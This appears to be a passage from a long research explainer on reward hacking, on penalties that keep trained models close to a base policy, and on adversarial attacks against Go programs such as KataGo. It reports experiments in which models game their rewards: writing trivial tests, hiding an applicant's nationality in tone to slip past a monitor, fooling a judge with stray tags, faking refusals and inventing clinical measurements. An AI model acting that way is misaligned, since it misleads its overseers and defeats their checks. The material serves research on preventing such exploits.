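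Nobody yet knows how to compute such an anchor for a large model. It would also limit novelty, because the agent could not take an action that any credible model of people rules out. Cohen and colleagues concede that this kind of anchoring could limit superhuman intelligence, and say it offers a path only to "non-catastrophic, decently-superhuman performance."

### Measuring where the agent ends up

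Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, agree that the usual penalty is weak, but they propose a better measure of closeness. The usual penalty for language models compares the probabilities of actions in each situation. They instead compare occupancy measures, which record how often a policy reaches each situation and takes each action there.

In a simulation of diabetes treatment, the proxy reward put too much weight on the cost of insulin. A trained policy gave slightly less insulin than the base policy, so its individual actions looked normal. The small differences accumulated, and patients' glucose levels ended up far outside the healthy range. A penalty on occupancy catches this because the agent spends its time in situations the base policy seldom reaches.

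They also replace KL with the chi-squared divergence, which averages the ratio of the agent's frequency to the base policy's, without taking its logarithm, and subtracts 1. The one-in-a-million choice that has a KL of 13.8 nats has a chi-squared divergence of about a million. The penalty uses the square root of this, about 1,000.

The new penalty comes with a guarantee. Laidlaw and colleagues assume that the proxy has a correlation of r with the true reward over the situations and actions that the base policy visits. They show that

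true gain ≥ (1/r) × (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × chi-squared))

where both gains are improvements over the base policy, in standard deviations under that policy. With r = 0.8, √(1 − r²) is 0.6. If the proxy gain is 2 and the square root of chi-squared is 2.5, the true gain is at least (2 − 1.5) / 0.8, or about 0.6. For the one-in-a-million choice, the amount to subtract is 600, so the guarantee is worthless unless the proxy improves by more than 600 standard deviations.

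Using chi-squared also addresses most of the heavy-tail argument, because no policy can raise its average score by more than the standard deviation of the anchor's scores times the square root of chi-squared. In the heavy-tail example, chi-squared is about 100,000 at the lower threshold and 100 million at the higher one, where the KL was nearly zero. The limit fails only when the anchor's scores have infinite variance.

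A chi-squared penalty answers Cohen and colleagues less well. It would heavily penalize the silent teacher, since behavior to which the imitator gives one chance in 22,000 has a chi-squared divergence of about 22,000. But the penalty still measures divergence from the imitator, so it remains small for behavior that the imitator wrongly treats as common.

Laidlaw and colleagues tested the penalties on five tasks in which optimizing the proxy does worse than the base policy. In the traffic task, self-driving cars rewarded for average speed blocked the on-ramps to keep the highway moving freely. The table gives the true reward with the penalties at their best strength. Higher is better, and scales differ between rows.

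| Task | Base policy | No anchor | KL on actions | Chi-squared on occupancy | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic lockdowns | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Diabetes | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | not tested |

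Every kind of anchor was far better than none. The KL penalty on actions gave essentially no improvement over the base policy for diabetes and the pandemic, while the occupancy penalty helped in both. For a language model that writes a single reply, comparing actions and comparing occupancy are the same, so the last row compares only chi-squared with KL. The difference between them is within the spread between training runs.

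These results somewhat overstate how well anchoring would work in practice. For each penalty, the researchers chose the strength that gave the highest true reward, which a designer wouldn't know, although the occupancy penalties also worked over a wider range of strengths. Occupancy is also hard to measure, so the method trains the agent against a second network's estimate of it, which may be wrong.

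In *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) consider the guarantee too weak in the worst case. They train the agent against the least favorable reward that has the assumed correlation with the proxy, and report better worst-case results than Laidlaw and colleagues' method. Their objective still contains a chi-squared penalty. The least favorable reward can be arbitrarily bad in situations that the base policy never visits, so the agent has a strong incentive to avoid them.

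The stronger distance, chi-squared, penalizes a discovery as much as an exploit of the same rarity. In the example, a discovery that the base policy would make one time in a million would therefore also need a proxy gain of more than 600 standard deviations.

### Repairing the reward

If the anchor only compensates for a bad reward, a better reward should make it unnecessary. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) describes a direct test of this with language models. With an ordinary reward model, which can overrate unfamiliar answers, training gave much better results with the KL penalty than without it. After the researchers fine-tuned the reward model to be pessimistic about such answers, the policy did better without the penalty and performed well despite ending up far from its starting point.

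*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) criticizes the KL penalty for limiting how much a policy can learn. It proposes instead steering training away from narrow peaks in the proxy reward, where the proxy is more likely to be wrong.

People can also correct a reward after seeing the behavior it produces. In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill keep the designer's reward and learn a correction to add to it.

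1. Train an agent on the current reward.
2. Show people pairs of attempts, one by the agent and one by a reference policy, and ask which they prefer.
3. Fit the correction to these choices. Leave the reward alone where it already agreed with people, and where it didn't, lower the score of the worse attempt in preference to raising that of the better one.
4. Repeat with the corrected reward.

The researchers tested reward repair on the traffic, pandemic, diabetes and tomato tasks. Policies trained on the repaired rewards beat the reference policy in all four, and did better than policies trained on the original reward plus the best of Laidlaw and colleagues' penalties. The method uses the reference policy only for comparison, and even a randomly initialized one worked. However, the preferences came from simulated people who chose according to the true reward, with some noise. In the diabetes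 task, the repaired reward also began to fail when the researchers optimized it for longer than they had during the repair.

Repair restricts novelty less than an anchor does, because no term in the objective penalizes behavior just for being unfamiliar. But it is limited by the judgment of the people who compare the agent's attempts. If they can't see why a new strategy is good, their comparisons will train the reward model to give it a low score, which is Silver and Sutton's objection to rewards based on human judgment. Pessimism can also lower the scores of good ideas that the reward model can't recognize. Repair also lets the agent exploit the flawed reward before it is corrected, which is harmless in a simulator but may not be elsewhere.

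### Approving each step for its foreseeable value

Repair fails if people can't detect the exploit. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose a method for that case, whose name stands for "Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval." Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action with all the reward that follows it, so an agent can learn early steps whose only use is to set up a later trick. MONA credits each step with

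immediate reward + overseer's approval

where the approval is an estimate of how useful the step will be, made without seeing how things turn out. The agent has no incentive to prepare a trick that pays off later, unless the overseer would approve of the preparation.

The researchers compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning on three tasks, giving both methods the same feedback. In one, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote tests for a programming problem and then code to pass them. Ordinary training taught it to write tests that were correct but trivial, so that poor code would pass. The MONA agent earned less reward in training, but its code did better on tests the researchers had held back.

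In another task, the model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from the rewritten text alone. The researchers had constructed the data so that nationality predicted the right answer perfectly. Ordinary training taught the model to signal nationality through its tone, describing the same finances more critically for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. A monitor looking for mentions of nationality didn't catch this. The MONA agent scored about as well as possible without knowing the nationality.

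The third task was a small grid in which an agent could block a camera and then collect the reward twice. Agents that optimized over a long enough horizon learned to block the camera, but the MONA agent didn't.

MONA doesn't prevent exploits that take one step, such as writing code that lists the expected answers or flattering a user. It also works only if approval isn't based on an action's results. When the researchers based approval in the loan task on what a frozen copy of the model went on to decide, the agent again learned to secretly pass along the applicant's nationality.

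An anchor compares the agent with what people would do. MONA instead lets an overseer approve steps that nobody would have thought of, if their value is clear once the agent proposes them, so MONA agents can in principle exceed people. But Farquhar and colleagues say that AlphaGo's move 37 would be "difficult, if not impossible" to learn this way, because it looked like a mistake to experts at the time. In 2025 they didn't recommend the method for current systems because they thought developers could still detect and fix those systems' exploits.

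How much novelty MONA allows depends on how the overseer judges each step. The strictest overseer approves only steps that would help them finish the task themselves. A less strict overseer judges how useful a step would be if the agent carried on, and an even less strict one asks a stronger forecaster, such as a prediction market. Each relaxation lets the agent learn better plans that the overseer couldn't have made, but also makes it easier to reward exploits by accident. In the loan task, traders in a prediction market might notice the hidden nationality and correctly predict a high score, leading the overseer to approve the step that hid it.

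## Whether anchors stop exploits in experiments

People disagree about whether the KL penalty works as a brake. Experiments can test this by measuring whether an agent trained with the penalty does better on the true reward than one trained without it. For language models, the true reward is usually human judgment, which is expensive to collect throughout a training run. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton avoided this expense by using a model in place of human judges.

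1. Pick a reward model and treat its scores as the truth. This is the "gold" model.
2. Have it judge a set of answers, and train other reward models, the proxies, on its judgments.
3. Train a language model against a proxy, and score the results with the gold model along the way.

The proxy score kept rising during training, while the gold score eventually fell. Adding a KL penalty did not measurably improve the gold score. This is consistent with *Conditioning Predictive Models*, which remarks that the penalty often does little more than ending training early would.

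### Sweeping the strength of the penalty

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with newer models in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. Their gold judge, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, scored about 164,000 answers from 0 to 9, and they fine-tuned smaller Qwen3 models to predict those scores. Fine-tuning raised the largest Qwen3 model's agreement with the gold judge from 0.42 to 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement. That model has 14 billion parameters.

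The proxy worked well on ordinary answers, but models could still exploit it. When three language models were trained against judges of this kind, most reached the top score of 9 while their gold scores collapsed. A larger judge only delayed the collapse.

To test the penalty, the researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model against the largest judge, with λ at 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1, and compared these runs with one that had no penalty. Exploitation, as measured by the gold judge, was similar at every setting.

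The training algorithm, GRPO, may be part of the reason. For each prompt it generates a group of answers (eight here), subtracts their average reward and divides by their standard deviation. The division changes the anchor's strength, because λ only matters relative to the scale of the rewards. If the eight answers all score close to 9, with a standard deviation of 0.05, then a λ of 0.1 acts like a λ of 0.005 on the original scale. The anchor therefore weakens as the scores become more alike, as they do when a model has found a reliable exploit. Liu and colleagues didn't test this explanation, and it can't account for Gao and his coauthors' result, since GRPO dates from 2024.

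A gold model can also miss exploits. Liu and colleagues trained other judges to reason at length before scoring, and policies trained against these judges kept gaining in gold score, but reading the answers revealed exploits. Asked for at least 350 words on habits that lead to success, the Llama policy wrote that "platform policy" forbade it to write text, made up a rule to justify the refusal, and added a note praising it. The gold judge gave this answer a 9. GPT-4.1, a different judge, preferred the policy's creative writing to Gemini 2.0 Flash's about 90% of the time.

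The researchers trained these policies without an anchoring penalty, so nobody knows whether one would have stopped the fake refusals. Refusing a harmless request is unusual, so an anchor should penalize the start of a refusal heavily. But the rest of the answer mostly repeats that the request breaks the rules, and repetition draws little penalty once it has begun, as with the silent teacher in Cohen and colleagues' experiment.

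### When the checker accepts wrong answers

Many developers now use a program instead of a learned judge to check answers where they can. These checkers also make mistakes. For example, a test suite may pass code with a bug the tests don't cover.

*Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) studies whether anchors stop exploits in a task small enough to calculate every probability exactly. A network with about 100,000 parameters multiplies two single-digit numbers. There are 64 questions and 100 possible answers, and the checker gives a reward of 1 to the right answer and to one wrong answer per question. The researchers first trained the network to be good at some questions and bad at others. On the hardest question, its training target gave the right answer a probability of about 1% and the accepted wrong answer about 4%.

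Before rescaling, the anchored optimum multiplies the starting probability of both accepted answers by exp(1 / λ), or about 28 at λ = 0.3. For the hardest question, starting exactly from the training target, this gives:

| λ | Right answer | Accepted wrong answer | Rejected answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very large | 1.0% | 4.0% | 95.1% |
| 0.3 | 11.6% | 47.7% | 40.7% |
| Close to zero | 19.6% | 80.4% | 0% |

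The right answer stays about a quarter as likely as the wrong one at every λ. The penalty can change how often the model gives an accepted answer, but it keeps the starting ratio of right to wrong answers among those accepted. So it protects against exploits only if training without it would make that ratio worse.

Training sometimes improves the mix of accepted answers. When each question accepted a different wrong answer, training without a penalty cut the wrong answers' share of the accepted ones, averaged over questions, from 12.8% to about 2.5%, and accuracy reached 97.8%. Raising λ to 0.3 returned the share to its starting value and lowered accuracy to 82.1%. Part of that loss probably comes from rejected answers, which also keep some probability at this λ, as the middle row of the table shows.

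The improvement came from the network using the same weights for all 64 questions. When an answer passes on one question, training tends to make it more likely on the others too, and when it fails on one, less likely on all of them. A wrong answer that passes on one question and fails on the other 63 therefore becomes less likely. Li and colleagues confirmed this by giving each question its own copy of the network. The number of questions a wrong answer passed on then no longer mattered.

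If all 64 questions accept the same wrong answer, no question trains the model away from it. With small training steps, the wrong answer's share ended at 16% on average, but runs differed widely. With steps three times as large, its share rose by 60 percentage points, with an increase in all ten runs. A penalty that restored the starting mix of answers would help a lot with the larger steps, but Li and colleagues tested it only with the small ones, where there was little shift to reverse.

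Their distinction probably matters for coding agents. Exploiting a gap in one problem's tests helps only on that problem, while editing the test file works on every problem. Li and colleagues suggest this could be why some studies find that reinforcement learning amplifies cheating and others find that models only keep the cheating they started with. They haven't tested the idea on a real language model.

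Whether a checker accepts a wrong answer everywhere or only in scattered cases also affects which flaws are worth fixing first. In another experiment, the checker made both kinds of error, and the researchers compared two repairs that removed the same number of errors. The trained network was 98.7% accurate after they removed the answer that worked everywhere, and 90.9% accurate after they removed the scattered ones. With larger training steps, the average gap was 38 percentage points.

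### Where the penalty helped

The penalty's clearest successes come from experiments with easily fooled judges. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reports experiments with several kinds of reward on Qwen 2.5 models of different sizes (0.5B means half a billion parameters). The mathematics rows in the table give the share of school-level word problems the model solved, and the other rows give the share of its answers that a judge preferred to reference answers.

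| Task and reward | Model | Before training | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient regularization |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, program checks the answer | 0.5B | 3.0% | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |
| Mathematics, program checks the answer | 1.5B | 37.5% | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |
| Mathematics, language model as judge | 0.5B | 3.0% | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
| Mathematics, language model as judge | 1.5B | 37.5% | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |
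| Following instructions, reward model | 0.5B | 12.8% | 12.8% | 16.9% | 18.5% |
| Following instructions, reward model | 1.5B | 20.6% | 21.7% | 27.6% | 29.2% |
| Following instructions, reward model | 3B | 26.3% | 44.2% | 52.8% | 59.2% |

The 1.9% comes from a model that learned to confuse its judge, another small language model, with stray brackets and invented HTML tags. The judge gave these answers high marks even though it had the correct answer to every problem. The KL penalty prevented most of the damage. When a program checked the answers instead, there was much less damage to prevent. The penalty then lowered the smallest model's score by eight points, unsurprisingly, since it kept the model close to a version of itself that solved 3% of the problems.

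Several differences, which nobody has varied one at a time, could explain why the penalty worked here and not for Liu and colleagues. The original model would rarely write brackets or invented tags, so a KL penalty penalizes them heavily. The experiments also used a variant of GRPO that doesn't divide rewards by their spread, so the anchor didn't weaken as the scores converged. And in the instruction-following task, the researchers searched for the best strength of each method, which a developer can do only with a trustworthy measure of quality. Laidlaw and colleagues also chose λ by the true reward in their simulations, where every anchor was far better than none.

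The last column shows the paper's own method, which steers training away from narrow peaks in the reward and doesn't compare the model with people or with its earlier self. Gradient regularization maximizes

expected reward − γ × (size of the gradient)²

where the gradient measures how much the expected reward would change if the model's weights changed slightly, and γ (gamma) sets the strength of the penalty. The reasoning behind it is that similar answers should usually deserve similar rewards. If a wrong answer scores badly and the same answer with extra brackets scores well, the proxy must be wrong about one of them. Exploits like this are such peaks, and the gradient is large near them. In one run against the language-model judge, the gradient grew just as the model began to exploit it.

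In practice, the algorithm computes the gradient, moves the weights slightly along it, computes the gradient again, and uses the difference between the two gradients to steer the weights toward flatter regions. In one experiment, this lengthened the policy update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, while generating the answers took 7.4 seconds.

Gradient regularization beat the KL penalty in every row, and it doesn't penalize unfamiliar answers. But some discoveries are also narrow peaks. Changing one line of a proof can ruin it, and the researchers concede that their assumption may not hold for reasoning tasks. The method could also steer a model toward a broad region where the proxy reward is too high. The researchers didn't see this happen, but it would be hard to detect because the gradient would look normal.

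They also tried periodically replacing the anchor with the current policy, as the makers of the 2022 Stratego agent had done. On a summarizing task with a gold reward model, this raised the share of summaries preferred to the human-written references from 62.2% to 78.1% for a one-billion-parameter model, but it made no difference for the strongest of the four models tested. In theory, *i* rounds of this have the same optimum as one round with λ divided by *i*. Simply lowering λ didn't do as well, so the gain came from the path training took. The researchers attribute it to flatter regions of the reward.

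### Errors that rarely come up

A judge may agree with people on nearly everything a model normally writes and still overrate a few unusual answers. In *How to post-train on a surrogate*, Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026) tested how anchored training handles such errors. A Qwen model with 27 billion parameters answered trivia questions after the user said they believed a wrong answer. The model could give only the correct answer or the user's, and the judge rewarded it for agreeing with the user.

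Because there were only two possible answers, the anchored optimum could be calculated exactly, so imperfect training does not affect the result. The model initially gave the wrong answer 3.1% of the time, and the anchored optimum at λ = 0.25 gave it 37.7% of the time.

People can check some of the model's answers and use the results to correct the judge, but a random sample contains mostly correct answers, on which the judge does no harm. After 256 checks, the error rate was still above 33%. The researchers propose a different way of choosing which answers to check.

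1. Consider every correction to the judge up to some fixed size.
2. For each correction, work out how likely each answer would become after anchored training against the corrected judge.
3. For each answer, take the highest of these probabilities, then rescale the results to sum to 1. This distribution is the "envelope".
4. Draw the answers for people to check from the envelope.

The envelope gives more weight to answers that a plausible mistake could make common, so no one has to know what the judge gets wrong. In the trivia task, half the answers it selected were wrong, and 256 checks cut the error to 2.1%, lower than before training. Finding every wrong answer at least once took about 450 draws with the envelope and more than 14,000 with random sampling.

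In a more realistic task, the same researchers had a four-billion-parameter model write clinical notes from conversations between doctors and patients. The judge rewarded complete notes, so it overrated notes with invented blood pressures and other vital signs. The researchers used a stronger language model in place of physicians as the source of truth. Another language model rewrote the judge's instructions after seeing eight labeled notes, and the researchers then trained the note-writer with DPO, a method whose ideal result is the anchored optimum.

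| Notes used to correct the judge | Notes with three or more invented vital signs | Quality, from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1.6% | 0.651 |
| Random sample | 19.8% | 0.563 |
| Envelope sample | 1.0% | 0.658 |

Both trained models had the same kind of anchor, so the difference comes from the judge. The anchor alone didn't keep the model from inventing measurements, even though the original model rarely did so. The better judge barely raised quality above its starting level, so in this task it prevented harm more than it improved the notes.

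### Why some developers leave the penalty out

*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking* says that developers working with checkable rewards have generally dropped the KL penalty so that models can move further from where they started. It gives the teams behind GLM-4.5 and Olmo, two families of open models, as examples. The Kimi team, which also develops open models, kept the penalty to make training more stable. Liu and colleagues left the penalty out of their main runs because it hadn't improved the results.

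Baronio, Marsella and colleagues (2025), in *Kevin*, set the penalty to zero for the first of these reasons. They trained a language model to write kernels, the small programs that do the heavy computation on graphics processors. A kernel that gave wrong results scored zero. A correct one scored

0.3 + (time taken by the reference program / time taken by the kernel)

so an honest kernel running at half the reference speed earned 0.8, while a copy of the reference program would earn about 1.3 for no work at all. The model did try copying the reference, and the researchers added strict rules to catch such tricks. They also tried giving partial credit for kernels that compiled, and the model then wrote kernels that compiled but weren't necessarily correct.

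A starting model with seven billion parameters exploited the reward and never learned the task. The researchers then successfully trained QwQ-32B, which has 32 billion. Their stated reason for switching was that the model needed to earn some reward honestly from the beginning, not that a larger model would be less inclined to cheat. But the two are connected. In the terms of Li and colleagues' experiment, the weaker model started with a bad mix, because a model that almost never writes a working kernel earns nearly all its reward by cheating, and training has little else to reinforce.

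The final system, Kevin, produced at least one correct kernel for 82% of 100 new tasks, compared with 56% for QwQ-32B, when each model had 16 parallel attempts with eight rounds of revision. The average speed of its best kernels rose from 0.53 to 1.10 times that of the reference. So a capable starting model and a well-guarded checker were enough here without an anchoring penalty. The researchers didn't run the same training with a penalty, so the result doesn't show how an anchor would have helped or hurt.

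Dropping the penalty is therefore reasonable when the checker is hard to fool, and it was the better choice for the smallest model in the mathematics experiment. It's much riskier when the reward comes from a language model, where it cut a 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 37.5% to 1.9%.

### An exploit inside a human-like game

Human data can guide an agent without a penalty, but the agent can still learn exploits. Tim Salimans and Richard Chen of OpenAI trained an agent to play the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge from one recorded human game (*Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration*, 2018). The player has to collect keys and treasure across many rooms, and random play almost never earns a point. They started the agent near the end of the recording and let it practice until it scored as well as the person had from there. Then they moved the starting point back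 a little and repeated the process until the agent could play from the beginning.

The agent followed the person's route for much of the game and beat the person's score. It also used a flaw in the emulator, the software that imitates the Atari console, to make a key reappear after it had been collected. Salimans and Chen rewarded only the game's score, so nothing in the training discouraged the trick.

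## Whether self-taught Go programs can be exploited

The guarantee for self-play in two-player zero-sum games holds only if training reaches an unbeatable policy. Ratings don't show how close a program comes to that, because they come mostly from games against similar programs. A more direct test is to train an adversarial policy, which learns only to beat one fixed agent. Its win rate gives a lower bound on how exploitable the agent is. A failed attack proves much less, since a better one might exist.

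Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) ran this test on KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program, in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*. David Wu created KataGo, which learns by self-play much as AlphaZero does. Even without search, its network plays at about the level of a top-100 European player. Enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo for practice and analysis since 2019, but the researchers knew of no one who had exploited the weaknesses they found.

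### Training an opponent for one program

The researchers froze KataGo's network so it couldn't adapt, then trained the adversary in games against it. The training resembled self-play, with three changes.

1. The adversary learned only from its own turns, because it was meant to beat KataGo, not to copy it.
2. When it searched ahead, it chose its own moves in the usual way but drew KataGo's replies from KataGo's actual network.
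3. It started with random weights and would have lost every game to full-strength KataGo. So it first played early versions of KataGo, then moved on to later versions and to more search as its win rate rose.

The second change lets the adversary set traps. Suppose a trap fails against only one reply, and KataGo's network gives that reply a 5% chance. An ordinary search rejects the trap because it evaluates each move against the opponent's best reply. The adversary's search uses the network's probabilities instead, so it rates the trap as 95% likely to work.

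Training the first adversary took 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo, and it won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search. A game of Go ends when both players pass. The adversary secured one corner and left scattered stones in KataGo's territory, and KataGo passed too early. On average, KataGo's network predicted a win by about 135 points when KataGo was one move from losing by 86.

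Human players would probably have agreed that the scattered stones were lost, and KataGo would have won. But the researchers used a computer scoring rule that KataGo had also trained with, and under that rule it lost. They then barred KataGo from passing until a pass could no longer affect the result. The adversary lost all 1,000 games against the patched program, so the researchers trained a new adversary, which found a much more serious weakness.

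### The ring

In Go, players take turns placing stones on a grid. Adjacent stones of the same color form a group, and the empty points next to the group are its liberties. A player captures an opponent's group by filling its last liberty. A group is dead if its owner can no longer save it, and players often leave dead stones on the board because capturing them would waste moves.

Wang and colleagues call the second adversary's strategy a cyclic attack. It has four steps.

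1. The adversary places a few stones, often a square of four, in one quarter of the board. They look dead, and KataGo takes a large lead elsewhere.
2. KataGo surrounds the four stones, and its own stones link up into a ring.
3. The adversary builds a second wall around the outside of the ring. In the game that the researchers analyze in detail, this took more than 100 moves.
4. When the ring can no longer escape, the adversary fills its remaining liberties and captures it, which wins the game.

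KataGo could have saved the ring in that game at any time before move 189. A person can defend against the attack by capturing the stones in the middle before the ring runs out of liberties. The researchers' Go expert thought that even a player with a few months' experience might find a saving move. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning typically stayed above 99% for most of a game, then collapsed, often just one move before the capture.

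### Strong against KataGo and weak against people

Training the cyclic adversary took 10% to 14% as much computation as training KataGo, depending on the estimate. The table shows the adversary's results against the unpatched KataGo. A visit is one simulated continuation in the search, and KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players at 4,096 visits.

| KataGo's search per move | Adversary's win rate | Games |
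|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 visits | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million visits | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million visits | 72% | 50 |

Ten million visits take more than an hour per move on a high-end home computer, so more search is not a practical defense. Search corrects the network's mistake only if a simulation reaches the capture. Otherwise it relies on the network's judgment of a position where the ring has not yet been captured. The adversary also learned to set traps that KataGo had to see further ahead to avoid. On average, KataGo's last chance to save the ring came about six moves before the capture when it had little search, and about eight moves before at 10 million visits. When the researchers let KataGo search five decisive positions from its lost games for a billion visits each, it still chose a losing move in all five.

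The adversary plays Go badly. A novice on the research team beat it twice, by 36.5 and 65.5 points. Over more than 2,300 games on the online server KGS, its rank settled at about 17 kyu, a beginner's level. Its search assumed that people would reply as KataGo does, but the researchers doubt that a better model of people would have helped much. The adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats professionals, and a novice beats the adversary. Earlier research had suggested that such cycles become rare in games like Go as players get stronger.

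People can use the attack too. Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, studied the adversary's games and then won 14 of 15 games against the strongest bot on KGS, a KataGo variant run by people outside the team. He also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would almost never lose. He beat KataGo and another program, Leela Zero, at 100,000 visits each. Other players repeated the attack against ELF OpenGo, FineArt and Sai.

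Go programs other than KataGo can also be exploited. Without further training, the adversary won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. Those rates are low, but even the best human players almost never beat these programs. Wang and colleagues also describe an attack by Timbers and colleagues that beat a copy of AlphaZero in 90% of games when the copy didn't search and 65% when it used 800 visits.

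### Why self-play left the gap

KataGo's mistake depends on the ring shape itself. When Wang and colleagues broke a ring by changing the color of one stone, KataGo's evaluation of the position changed dramatically, even though the best move stayed the same and the score barely changed.

One proposed cause is the network's design. KataGo used a convolutional network, in which each layer updates its description of a point from nearby points. Wu suggested that information travels around the ring and returns to where it started without the network detecting this, so the network counts the same liberties repeatedly and rates the ring as very safe.

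Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this by replacing the convolutional layers with a vision transformer, in which each part of the board can use information directly from every other part. They trained it from scratch by self-play, and it won two of three games against professionals. On their project website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, they rate it just short of superhuman at 32,768 visits. At 65,536 visits, it still lost 78% of its games to the cyclic adversary after they had trained the adversary further against it. Even the original adversary, which had never played a transformer, won 2.5% of its games when the transformer used 512 visits.

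The transformer was small, and its attacker had used more than four times as much training computation, including the original attack on KataGo. Tseng and colleagues don't rule out that a much deeper transformer would do better, but the result shows that a program can have this weakness without convolutional layers.

They consider self-play a likely remaining cause. Suppose a network wrongly rates rings as safe. In self-play, the same network controls both sides, so the side with the ring doesn't defend it and the other side doesn't attack it. The ring survives, which seems to confirm the network's judgment. To punish the mistake, an opponent would first have to give up much of the board, and a network that misses the ring's weakness rates that plan as losing.

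Training rarely produces the positions that would expose the mistake. Wang and colleagues list other gaps that Wu had already fixed by hand, which he could do only because he knew what was missing. He gave KataGo a separate program for reading ladders, another that counts liberties, and a large collection of variations for one complicated opening.

Training determines how often the network encounters a ring, and the network's design affects how well it generalizes from those few examples, so both could matter. Nobody has changed the training method while keeping everything else the same, so the case against self-play rests partly on ruling out other explanations.

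### Adding the missing positions

From December 2022, KataGo's developers started 0.08% of its self-play games from positions in which a cyclic attack was under way. Wu chose the positions by hand and added contrasting versions of the same group with different numbers of liberties. By May 2023, the original adversary almost never won. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the improved KataGo, and the adversary won 47% of games at 4,096 visits, still by capturing a ring.

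Tseng and colleagues attacked later versions of KataGo, after the share of seeded games had grown to a few tenths of a percent. One new adversary, which didn't use rings, set up a position in which KataGo needlessly let it capture two stones. KataGo couldn't capture one stone back as it normally would, because that would have repeated an earlier board position, which the rules forbid. The exchange brought one of the adversary's dead groups back to life. This "gift attack" won 91% of games against the December 2023 version at 512 visits, well above the 64 or so that KataGo needs to be superhuman. It won less often when KataGo searched more.

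In February 2024, KataGo's developers added positions from the gift attack and from a newer cyclic attack. Tseng and colleagues then trained another cyclic adversary, which captured larger, oblong rings. It won 56% of games against the May 2024 version at 65,536 visits.

They also tried a more systematic defense on a copy of the original KataGo network.

1. Train the defender until it reliably beats the current attacker. In this step, 18% of the games are against the attacker and the rest are ordinary self-play.
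2. Train the attacker until it wins again, or until it uses up its computing budget.
3. Repeat for nine rounds.

With a modest amount of search, each defender learned to beat its latest attacker and all earlier ones. But the ninth defender still lost 42% of its games to the final attacker at 65,536 visits. A separate adversary, which started from an early version of the original attacker, used about 5% as much computation as the defender and won 81% of games at 512 visits. It won only 4% at 4,096 visits, so the defense made some attacks harder.

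| Program attacked | Defense | Attack | Visits | Attacker's win rate | Attacker's training relative to the program's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, May 2023 | Seeded positions | Ring | 4,096 | 47% | 13% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Seeded positions | Gift | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Seeded positions | Ring | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | More seeded positions | Large ring | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
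| Ninth defender | Repeated attack and defense | Ring | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| Ninth defender | Repeated attack and defense | Ring, new attacker | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| Vision transformer | Different network design | Ring | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

The networks learned to defend against the kinds of ring they had already been attacked with but not against new ones. People see the differences between these rings as minor, and an amateur can defend against them almost every time.

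The repeated training also seems to have slightly reduced the defender's general strength, since the original KataGo beat it in 66% of games at 4,096 visits. Training the attackers took 18 times as much computation as training the defenders. Tseng and colleagues think that faster ways of finding varied attacks might eventually make a Go program secure, because defending against any one fixed attack takes little computation.

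A 2024 project called ResTNet combined convolutional and transformer layers. According to Tseng and colleagues, the hybrid was more robust than a convolutional network on a set of ring positions but still vulnerable. In August 2026, KataGo's public training run began moving to transformer networks, which are stronger and more efficient than all its earlier models, according to its update log. Nobody appears to have published an attack on these networks yet.

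### Whether human games would have helped

No one has attacked two otherwise identical Go programs, one trained on human games and one trained without them, and compared the results. The list of beaten programs doesn't settle whether human games make a difference either. ELF OpenGo and Leela Zero learned through AlphaZero-style self-play. FineArt and Golaxy, which also lost to cyclic attacks, are closed source, and the published accounts of the attacks don't specify whether either program trained on human games.

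KataGo provides some evidence because it had already used human games in a limited way. KataGo's *Experimental Neural Nets*, an undated release note, describes networks that used human and other outside data for 5% to 10% of their training. This data supplied only starting positions for self-play, along with occasional "hint" positions in which the networks gave extra search to a surprising good move.

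The release note says that the new networks might be slightly weaker in pure self-play, perhaps because they had to learn shapes that rarely came up there. The developers hoped the networks would cope better with other opponents. KataGo's documentation later described outside data as unnecessary for reaching top strength, with mild benefits against some opponents and noticeable benefits for analyzing situations that occur in human games but not in self-play.

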